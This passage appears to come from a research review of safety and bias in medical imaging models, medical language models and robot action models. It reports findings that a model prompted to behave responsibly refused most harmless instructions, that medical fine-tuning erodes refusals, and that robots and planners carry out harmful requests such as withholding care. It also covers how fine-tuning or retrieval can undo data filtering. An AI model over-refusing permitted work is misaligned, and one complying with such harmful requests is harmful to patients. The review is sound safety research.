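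*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tests the mix of patients more directly. The researchers pretrained disease classifiers on synthetic scans and fine-tuned them on real ones. Classifiers pretrained on scans that copied the demographic skew of the real data did worse than those trained on real scans alone, while classifiers pretrained on demographically balanced scans did better. Both results held for every amount of real data tested, so fine-tuning did not erase the effect of the pretraining mix.

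### Missed disease in chest X-rays

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that could have inherited bias from both web data and medical data. Its developers started with the web-trained weights of CLIP and trained them further on X-rays and written reports from a Boston hospital. CheXzero diagnoses by comparing an X-ray with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and choosing the closer match.

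The team looked mainly at underdiagnosis, which means calling an ill patient healthy. In the Boston data, CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often, and Black women more often still. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. In a Spanish collection, the team measured how often the model missed each of 48 kinds of finding. The miss rate differed by more than 5 points between the sexes for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45.

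On 666 images from CheXpert, the model was at least as accurate as three radiologists at spotting three conditions, but its accuracy varied much more between patient groups than theirs did. The test was small, with few patients in some groups.

CheXzero's features also contain a lot of information about the patient's sex, age and race. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on them, using 480 X-rays balanced across these three attributes. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists who saw the same images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

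An encoder can pick up information about race without learning any stereotype, so this result does not prove that the model learned to sort people by race in pretraining. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran similar probes on three encoders. DINOv2, trained on general images, scored 0.76 for race, and RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays, scored 0.78. The X-rays themselves contain the information, and a good general encoder can extract it without specialising in medical images.

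To test whether the information affects diagnosis, Askari and Golnari erased whatever a linear classifier could use to identify age, race and sex, then trained new diagnostic classifiers on the altered features. Classifiers trained on the original features from BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text, underdiagnosed patients under 40 at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher than patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

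Age information in the features therefore seems to contribute to missed disease in young adults. The racial gap with BiomedCLIP also narrowed, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but that change could be due to chance. Erasure also made patients over 80 slightly more likely than the largest age group to be underdiagnosed, whereas before they had been slightly less likely.

### Gaps that need no pretraining

Some racial gaps may have little to do with what the encoder learned. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and its developer sets a threshold above which the image counts as showing disease. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score of everyone in one group, ill or healthy. The ranking of people within that group stays the same, so the group's AUROC does not change. But more of its healthy members score above the threshold and are wrongly flagged as ill.

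In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public encoders. Within each of two US hospitals, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly by race, but false alarm rates did for 107 classifiers at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

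The team repeated the test with 22 encoders it had pretrained itself, some of them on racially balanced X-rays, and with a network with random weights, and found the same pattern. The random network had no pretraining, so the false-alarm gap does not require it. The gap could come from the data used to train the classifier, or from differences in how ill the patients were and how the hospital took their X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains the model.

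CheXzero's errors are partly consistent with a badly placed threshold. The groups it more often mislabeled as healthy were also less often mislabeled as ill.

These results do not completely rule out an effect of pretraining. In the Boston data, a racial difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so the test would have missed gaps as small as those Khan and colleagues reported. The results for age also differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks one group's images less well. This agrees with the retinal study, although disease may be harder to see in some age groups.

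*FairMedFM*, a benchmark by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), also suggests that the encoder is not the main source of many gaps. It tested 20 models on 17 medical image datasets, and different models tended to have similar gaps on the same dataset. If pretraining were the main cause, the gaps should depend more on the model.

### How contrastive training can strengthen a bias

CheXzero and many other medical VLMs learn by contrastive training, which teaches a model to match each image with its own report. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* by Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) argues that this method can amplify a bias already present in an archive. For image i in a batch of patients, the training program reduces the loss

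L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and report j, and the constant τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own report and less similar to the others.

When two patients in a batch have the same disease, recognising it is not enough to match an X-ray to the right report. Suppose both have pneumonia and an X-ray fits their two reports equally well. The fraction in the formula then cannot exceed one half, so the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, unless the model can tell the two patients apart. Signs of age or sex in the X-ray could help it do so if the reports contain matching hints.

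Training also pushes the X-ray away from the other patient's report, even though that report describes the same disease. Mehda and colleagues explain that this mistake is more common when software summarises the reports and drops details. They cite evidence that minority patients' records are more often summarised badly. If so, the error most affects groups that already have few examples in the archive, and the features become more imbalanced than the data.

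The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it harms patients. Lotfinia and colleagues tested one part of it by pretraining some encoders on reports with words for race, sex and age removed, and others on reports with a sentence stating all three. AUROC did not differ significantly by race within a hospital in either case.

Mehda and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning cannot remove bias from contrastive training, but they call this a strong hypothesis. Their main evidence is *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), a workshop study of four models. Fine-tuning made all four more accurate, and the highest accuracy rose from 49.4 to 59.6 percent, but the gaps between demographic groups stayed or widened. The study cannot show that these gaps came from contrastive training, because the fine-tuning data could also have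 produced them.

Contrastive models can also learn shortcuts that involve no demographic group. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models and found that performance differed mainly by age and was more even across sex and race. All six also did worse on images without a chest drain, a tube used to treat problems such as a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the tube will recognise patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment. This fault almost certainly comes from hospital images rather than web images.

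### A remedy during fine-tuning

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such gaps in a model that writes chest X-ray reports. During fine-tuning, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal activations. The training program then adjusts the model to make those predictions harder while keeping its reports accurate.

The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without this step, on the Boston data. GREEN is a score from 0 to 100 that reflects clinically important errors, and BLEU-1 measures how many words match the radiologist's report. Each gap is the difference in GREEN score between the groups with the best and worst reports.

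| Measure | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall GREEN (higher is better) | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Overall BLEU-1 (higher is better) | 38.2 | 34.9 |
| GREEN gap by age | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| GREEN gap by sex | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| GREEN gap by race | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The reports became slightly worse overall. Their quality became more equal by age and sex, but less equal by race. Part of the racial result may reflect differences in age and sex between the racial groups, because the racial gap fell from 6.3 to 4.8 when the team compared patients of the same age group and sex. On the Spanish collection, FairLLaVA lost no overall quality, but the age gap fell only from 31.5 to 30.5.

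The paper's main measure divides a model's overall score by one plus its gap, so a poor model with a small gap can rank above a better one. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, had an overall GREEN score of 16.1 and a racial gap of 1.9, so it gets 16.1/2.9, or about 5.6. FairLLaVA gets about 3.1, although its overall GREEN score is more than twice as high. A hospital would need to see the overall score and the gap separately.

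The method also needs each training patient's age, sex and race, which many archives lack. Bhosale and colleagues show that software can estimate missing labels from the X-rays, with some errors. They keep the image encoder frozen, so it retains whatever it learned in pretraining, and another developer who builds on it will have to deal with that again.

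## Does specialist training weaken the base model's safeguards?

Specialist training can make a model more dangerous without teaching it anything harmful. The base model may know which doses of a drug are lethal but usually refuse to tell someone who wants to hurt a relative. If specialist training leaves that knowledge in place but makes the model less likely to refuse, the model will reveal it more often. Some medical models refuse far less often than comparable general models, though others refuse about as often or more. Most VLAs have no way to refuse at all. For them, the question is whether they still recognise a harmful request, and whether recognising it changes what the arm does.

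### Why refusals are easier to lose than knowledge

Developers of general models usually teach refusals after pretraining, using examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. As in the two-weight example, fine-tuning tends to preserve earlier learning if it causes no errors on the specialist data. But refusals do cause errors on medical question sets, which pair each question with an answer, so a model that refuses is always wrong.

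Suppose a model refuses a question with probability r. When it does answer, it gives the answer in the training data with probability q. The loss on that question is

loss = −log(1 − r) − log q

The first term is zero only if the model never refuses. If the model refuses a question about opioid doses half the time, the term is 0.69, and training can lower it by making refusals less likely. If it refuses one time in a hundred, the term is only 0.01. Most of the pressure to refuse less therefore comes from legitimate questions that look like harmful ones, which are common in medicine. Knowing how to poison someone adds nothing to either term, so this training does not remove that knowledge.

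Real training is more complicated than this, but Nakao and Takemoto (2026) offer a similar explanation in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They suggest that training on clinical questions and answers rewards a model for complying, which may weaken the tendency to refuse that it learned earlier.

Robot recordings are even more one-sided. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the robot finishes the task. Some developers also delete the moments when the arm is still. A model trained on such data gets no examples in which the right response is to do nothing.

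### Robots that carry out harmful requests

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether the purpose of a request affects what a robot does. They added a reason to each instruction for five simulated kitchen tasks. For example, one instruction was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Each harmful reason came in three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly. A harmless reason of similar length served as a control. The objects and required movements stayed the same throughout.

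π0.5 completed the task in 97.1 percent of the control runs. It completed 95.4 percent when the instruction implied harm, 96.6 percent when it stated the harm and 95.4 percent when it announced it, with 175 runs for each version. The purpose made no visible difference.

The other robot model, a version of OpenVLA called OpenVLA-OFT, failed to complete any of the 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even the harmless controls. It completed 19 of 20 runs without a reason. Its fine-tuning data had only one fixed wording for each task, so the extra sentence seems to have caused the failures. If the test had included only harmful requests, these failures would have looked like the result of a safeguard.

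Karne and Balaji also found that external text filters often miss harm that a request only implies.

Harm can also come from the objects involved. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and dangerous tasks that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. The team fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 recordings of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

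The same thing happened on a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards. π0 completed 46.0 percent of safe tasks and 39.6 percent of dangerous ones, with 100 trials for each instruction. In tasks that involved handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89 percent of safe handovers and 82 percent of dangerous ones.

A robot that failed to complete a dangerous task was not necessarily refusing it. In simulation, π0 completed 33 percent of the dangerous tasks on average, but in 61 percent it reached the point just before the harm would become hard to prevent. Many of its failures therefore came close to causing harm, for instance when it lost its grip at the last moment.

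Early in training, the models were safe only because they could hardly do any tasks, safe or dangerous. Training on safe tasks gave them skills that worked almost as well on dangerous ones, but did not teach them to distinguish the two. These results therefore do not show that fine-tuning removed a safeguard.

### Does the robot model still recognise harm?

A robot that obeys a harmful request might still represent it internally as harmful. To look for signs of this, Karne and Balaji trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions. They trained each probe on blunt requests and controls from all but one task and tested it on the remaining task.

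One study followed two families of models from language model to vision-language model (VLM) to vision-language-action model (VLA). One family runs from Llama 2 through Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT, and the other from Gemma through PaliGemma to π0.5. The study measured probes for harmful instructions by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. The probes were almost perfect on the language models and VLMs, but AUROC fell after robot training.

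| How the instruction expresses the harm | Drop in AUROC, Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | Drop in AUROC, PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implies it | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| States it as a fact | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Announces it bluntly | 0.14 | 0.03 |

All six drops are statistically significant. The largest are for instructions with implied harm, which filters tend to miss. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82 percent of these instructions.

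It is less clear what the probes detected. A simple classifier that only counted the words in each instruction, without using any of the models, scored 0.97 to 1.00. The probes on the VLMs may therefore have relied on telltale words rather than any representation of harm. Karne and Balaji note that this can't explain the drop, since every model received the same text. But robot training may have made the model's representation of the exact words less precise, which would lower the score even if the VLM had never represented harm.

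The information may also have moved to parts of the network that the probes did not search, or taken a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Both VLAs had a final round of fine-tuning on the simulated kitchen tasks, and that narrow stage could have caused the loss. Robot training also damages a VLM's general knowledge, so the drop may be part of that wider loss.

Chen and colleagues suspect that VLAs have knowledge of hazards that does not affect the arm's movements. They point out that the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests, although it missed every case of property damage. This is only indirect evidence about the robots, because π0 was built on a different and much smaller VLM.

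There is better evidence that a robot can encode part of an instruction without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object in view. In simulation, four robot models still went for the originally named object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. On real robot arms, π0.5 completed the new request in 5.8 percent of trials and GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, in 3.3 percent.

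Linear probes nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations of both models. This was an easy test, because the probes used the activations for the instruction, which contained the object's name, but it still rules out that the models had lost the information about which object was requested. Fine-tuning had changed how the models organised this information, so that the activations varied more with the scene and less with the requested object.

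These instructions were all harmless, but a model that ignores the name of the object it should pick up seems unlikely to stop because of a subtler sign that a request is harmful.

Robot models do follow language when their training requires it. Jang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7 in a kitchen where all ten training tasks used the same layout, so the model could not infer the task from the scene. When they replaced the instruction with one for another task, two versions of the model completed the newly instructed task in 92 and 96 percent of runs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each simulated scene usually came with one task, which allowed the kind of shortcut described earlier. By the same logic, information about harm should affect the arm only if the training data include cases where that information changes the right action.

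### Teaching a robot not to act

Many robot models do not even wait for an instruction before moving. Jang and colleagues gave six models an empty instruction in 200 simulated runs each. Every model moved in every run, and five of the six completed some task in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of runs. They also gave the two versions of GR00T N1.7 impossible instructions, such as eating the cream cheese. Both versions always started moving, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 percent of runs. None of the six models stayed still when the prompt included a sentence telling the robot not to move if it had no task.

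The team then tried to train GR00T N1.7 to hold still when its instruction was blank, vague or made of random letters. They replaced about 15 percent of the fine-tuning instructions with such inputs and repeated the training with three random seeds. In 1,800 runs with these inputs, none of the resulting models completed a task, but the arm often drifted. Depending on the input, it stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position in 87.5 to 100 percent of runs for one model, 25 to 81 percent for another and 1 to 57 percent for the third.

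The models also didn't apply this lesson to instructions that looked normal but made no sense. When an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three models moved the robot every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of runs. They had learned to recognize empty or garbled instructions, but not to check whether the robot could carry out the request.

Chen and colleagues had more success with direct examples of refusal. A program generated recordings in which the arm received a dangerous instruction, approached the objects and returned to its resting position before doing any harm. The team combined equal numbers of these and the safe recordings and fine-tuned the models again. On the real arm, π0's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, while its rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4 percent.

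In simulation, π0 still completed 4 percent of the dangerous tasks. Most of the failures were on tasks whose safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The refusal recordings seem to have covered the same dangerous tasks as the test, so the result does not show that the robot would refuse a new kind of hazard.

A robot may also need to stop halfway through a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the original OpenVLA-OFT begin a forbidden task, then handed control to versions trained not to do it. Some that never started the task themselves still finished it when they took over partway. Others left it unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

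The team's own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), uses recordings of the forbidden task but replaces the recorded movements. At every moment in the recording, the correct action becomes to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model learns this alongside the original movements for permitted tasks, and training minimises the sum

loss = error on holding still in the forbidden task + error on the recorded movements in permitted tasks

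Each error is the average difference between the model's commands and the target commands. Without the first part, the model still completed the forbidden task in nearly every run. Without the second, it held still but could no longer do any permitted task.

When the models took over a forbidden task partway through, the original model completed it in 99.7 percent of runs and the SAFI model in 1.3 percent. In the same test, a model trained to return to rest, as in *HazardArena*, completed 11.6 percent of forbidden tasks and had accidents such as drops in 4.1 percent of runs. The SAFI model dropped nothing. It completed 96.9 and 93.1 percent of permitted tasks in two of the test sets, compared with 99.2 and 94.2 percent for the original.

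Liu and colleagues tested one robot model in simulation, using one random seed for training. They included only tasks in which holding still would be safe. Holding still is the wrong response if, for example, the gripper is already pressing on someone's hand. The forbidden tasks were ordinary, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. SAFI teaches a model to obey a ban on a particular task, but someone still has to work out which tasks to ban.

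### Refusals before and after medical training

Medical language models answer in words, so their refusals are easier to compare. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,345 conversations in Japanese in which a user presses for help that would breach medical ethics. Two AI models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model made from it, averaged 4.50. Between the 32-billion-parameter versions of the base and medical models, the average fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

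Before medical training, the larger Qwen3 model scored 0.80 higher on safety than the smaller one. Medical training therefore lowered the safety score by more than quadrupling the model's size had raised it. The result is consistent at both sizes, but it comes from one family of medical models.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences between models. Its benchmark, MedHarm, contains 1,100 requests for dangerous medical information, many of which sound like professional questions. An AI judge counted a reply as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and as actionable if it gave concrete steps someone could follow. The table shows two general models and several others from the same families.

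| Model | Further training | Unsafe replies (%) | Actionable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | General | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 20.7 | 18.6 |
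| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6 | 19.1 |

Medical content alone does not explain the weaker safeguards. One medical model and a model with general further training both gave unsafe replies less than 5 percent of the time, at about the same rate, while UltraMedical, another medical model, gave them in more than 60 percent of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that both the goal and the subject of fine-tuning matter. The models also differ in their data and other training choices, so the table can't show which difference caused the gap.

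The effect of specialist training also depends on how safe the general model was to begin with. The Aloe model in the Llama family gave unsafe replies 22.3 percentage points more often than its general counterpart, but the one in the Qwen family only 1.9 points more often. The general Qwen model already gave unsafe replies to a fifth of the requests, so there were fewer refusals for specialist training to remove.

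These comparisons measure a lost safeguard only if each medical model started from the general model in the table, which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. If a developer instead started from the pretrained version of Llama, without that training, the medical model would lack a safeguard that its base never had. The result for a patient would be the same, but preserving the base model's behaviour would not fix the problem.

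### Biased judgements and pressure from patients

Medical training may also affect how evenly a model treats patients. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. They wrote 40 pairs of cases that differed only in details such as the patient's sex or age, or whether the patient lived in a city. The base model gave biased judgements in 6 pairs and the fine-tuned model in 13.

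The paper reports that the fine-tuned model had significantly more biased pairs (13) than DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, which had 4 each (p = 0.027 by Fisher's exact test). The same test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the fine-tuned model against its base model, which had 6, so the increase after fine-tuning could be due to chance. A test that matched the two models' answers case by case would be more suitable, since both judged the same 40 pairs.

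The fine-tuned model was also more easily swayed by patients who denied what their test results showed, such as a person with signs of alcohol-related liver damage who claimed not to drink. Under this pressure, the base model abandoned 27 percent of its correct judgements and the fine-tuned model abandoned 50 percent. The reported significance tests cover each model separately and do not compare the two.

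Even if both increases are real, they could come from a weakened safeguard or from the medical data. Shen and colleagues suspect that medical data concentrate existing biases, but they did not test the data separately. In the triage study described earlier, fine-tuning a different Qwen model made its decisions more consistent, so the effect of medical training on fairness varies.

### A language model in charge of a hospital robot

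Nakao and Takemoto studied a system that combines the two fields, in which a language model plans the actions of a robot that attends to patients. They gave each model a description of a simulated room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The model could choose from 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. They then gave it 270 harmful instructions, including instructions to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine and refuse water to a patient who speaks a foreign language.

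An AI judge decided whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The 72 models broke them in 54.4 percent of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 6.3 to 98.1 percent. Models were more likely to follow instructions that could pass for normal work, such as changing a device's settings, than instructions involving theft or obvious destruction. The tests judged only the models' plans, and no robot carried them out.

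The study compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke the principles less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.451). Individual pairs differed widely in both directions. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was safer than its Gemma 3 counterpart at 27 billion parameters but less safe at 4 billion.

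Newer and larger open models generally did better. Commercial models that run on their developers' servers did better still, with a median rate of 23.7 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for models that anyone can download. Hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company may have to choose from the less safe, downloadable models.

### Why UltraMedical looks safe in one test and dangerous in another

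Nakao and Takemoto take UltraMedical as evidence that medical training can preserve safety if developers design it carefully. But in the MedHarm table, 61.2 percent of UltraMedical's replies were unsafe, compared with 1.6 percent for its general counterpart. Both findings concern the same model, so the difference between them must have more to do with the tests than with how careful its developers were.

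The general Llama models started out much safer on MedHarm than in the hospital room. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly everything and could hardly get safer. In the hospital room, the 17 Llama models broke the principles in 80.7 percent of cases on average, and each did so in more than 60 percent, so they had few refusals to lose.

Part of the reason may be that the hospital test asked for commands in a fixed computer format. Nakao and Takemoto point out that refusals a model learned in ordinary conversation often carry over poorly to such formats. A general model can therefore refuse to describe a harmful act but still write the command for it. Putting a language model in charge of a robot may remove much of the model's safeguards before any medical training begins.

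UltraMedical could also have scored better because it was worse at planning. OpenVLA-OFT looked safe for that reason, and a medical model that plans badly may do less harm than one that follows a cruel instruction exactly. Nakao and Takemoto found that most models rarely refused harmless instructions, but they counted only explicit refusals, which would miss a model that tried to help and failed. Counting how many harmless instructions UltraMedical and its counterparts completed would help show whether poor planning explains its score.

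The larger MedGemma and the medical model with only 4.8 percent unsafe replies on MedHarm are less puzzling exceptions. MedGemma's size may have helped, since larger open models were generally safer in the hospital test, but the larger II-Medical lost more safety than the smaller one. The other model may have stayed safer because its medical training changed it less. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

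The robot experiments give a clearer answer because only the training data varied. Robots trained only on completed tasks also carried out dangerous ones, and they stopped reliably only after training on examples of stopping. The medical comparisons include no such experiment, which would require training the same general model twice on the same medical data, once with examples of suitable refusals added.

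Reminding a model of its responsibilities is a poor substitute for such training. Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 models that had broken the principles more than 80 percent of the time and added a reminder to behave responsibly to their prompts. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. The reminder also made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent, which would make it useless as a hospital attendant.

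## Can filtering the training data prevent the problem?

Developers can also remove unwanted material from the pretraining data, so that the base model never learns it. This works fairly well for facts that appear in a recognisable set of documents, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Filtering suits specialist models less well. A medical model, for example, needs much of the knowledge that a filter would remove, and its developer's own training data would soon reintroduce it. Stereotypes are harder still to filter out, because a model can learn them from millions of individually harmless sentences. Changing the mix of pretraining data can weaken a stereotype, but only gradually.

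### How a filter chooses what to remove

Document filtering removes whole pages from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They first had an AI model list terms typical of the subject, drawn from 24,453 documents about it. A program then searched every page of the pretraining data for these terms, and about 92 percent of the pages passed. In the full version, a small classifier estimates the probability that each of the other pages contains the unwanted knowledge, and pages that score above a chosen threshold are removed. The classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the language model.

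Token filtering works inside a page. A news report about the war in Syria might contain one sentence on how sand flies spread a skin disease, and a token filter can block that sentence and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training on predicting them. Its loss on a page is

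loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token xₜ, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the second, the training program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The classifier for this is harder to make, because nobody has labelled web text token by token. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2. They used AI models to describe its features and pick out the medical ones, about 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

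Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a linear probe on a much smaller language model and filtered the corpus with that probe. The small model reads text in both directions, because the words on either side of a term such as "virus" determine whether it refers to medicine or computing.

### What the two kinds of error cost

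A filter can miss medical text and remove text that is not medical. Suppose a collection of pages contains 1,000 medical tokens, and a filter flags 1,200 tokens, 900 of them medical. Its recall, the share of medical tokens it catches, is 90 percent, and its precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, is 75 percent. The model can still learn from the 100 medical tokens the filter missed, and it loses 300 tokens that are not medical. Lowering the filter's threshold for flagging a token raises recall and usually lowers precision.

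Filtering becomes much less effective when the classifier misses even a little more of the unwanted text. Rathi and Radford found this when they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. Lowering the threshold so that more text is removed can compensate for a poor classifier, because larger models can learn the harmless subjects from whatever text remains, but every model then does somewhat worse on everything. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much. Their strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This took out 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss on general tests.

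General tests may not reveal which people a filter removes from the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. One toxicity classifier removed 0.89 and 0.21 percent, respectively. The two quality filters removed far more text, including a larger share of the mentions of Western men than of Western women. The one that keeps pages similar to those popular on Reddit removed 33.1 percent of the mentions of Western women and 44.6 percent of those of Western men.

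A filter meant to reduce prejudice can therefore create a new imbalance. In medicine, this imbalance could do real harm, and the retinal study showed that fine-tuning may not correct it. A specialist developer may also be unable to check for it. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most of the recent ones describe their filters vaguely and do not publish them.

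### A language model without medicine

Rathi and Radford removed medicine because it is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and easy to test. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, which is small by current standards. To express how much medicine a filtered model had failed to learn, they worked out how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well:

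slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, document filtering slowed the learning of medical text about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. After training, the token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

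The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the US licensing exam. On common health questions from the public, the token-filtered models' answers scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but wrong, which would be more dangerous in a clinic. One linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

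Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not at other sciences or the humanities. The researchers also compared it with document filtering, using models of 521 million parameters and varying the share of text removed from 3 to 50 percent. Among models that knew equally little medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

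Earlier work had suggested that a model needs some experience of bad material to learn to refuse it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

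Their explanation is that token filtering makes the task easy, since the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, linear probes on the filtered models did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease, because both were equally unfamiliar. Such a model can learn to refuse all of medicine, but it would probably be much worse at refusing a poisoner's question about opioid doses while answering a doctor's.

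### How much later training can a filtered model withstand?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, then fine-tuned them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning this material after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

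The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the filtered models regained none of the filtered knowledge. This matters for robots because their specialist data rarely overlaps with what a developer would want to filter out. For example, if a planner's base model never learned how to culture a pathogen, fine-tuning it on recordings of an arm folding towels is unlikely to teach it. But the filtered models did well on a 1,000-question test when each question came with the abstract containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the filter's effect.

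Resistance also depends on who is doing the fine-tuning and with what resources. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about 50 dollars in computing time. This excludes the cost of obtaining suitable text, which may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues took their text from a project that had spent over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests.

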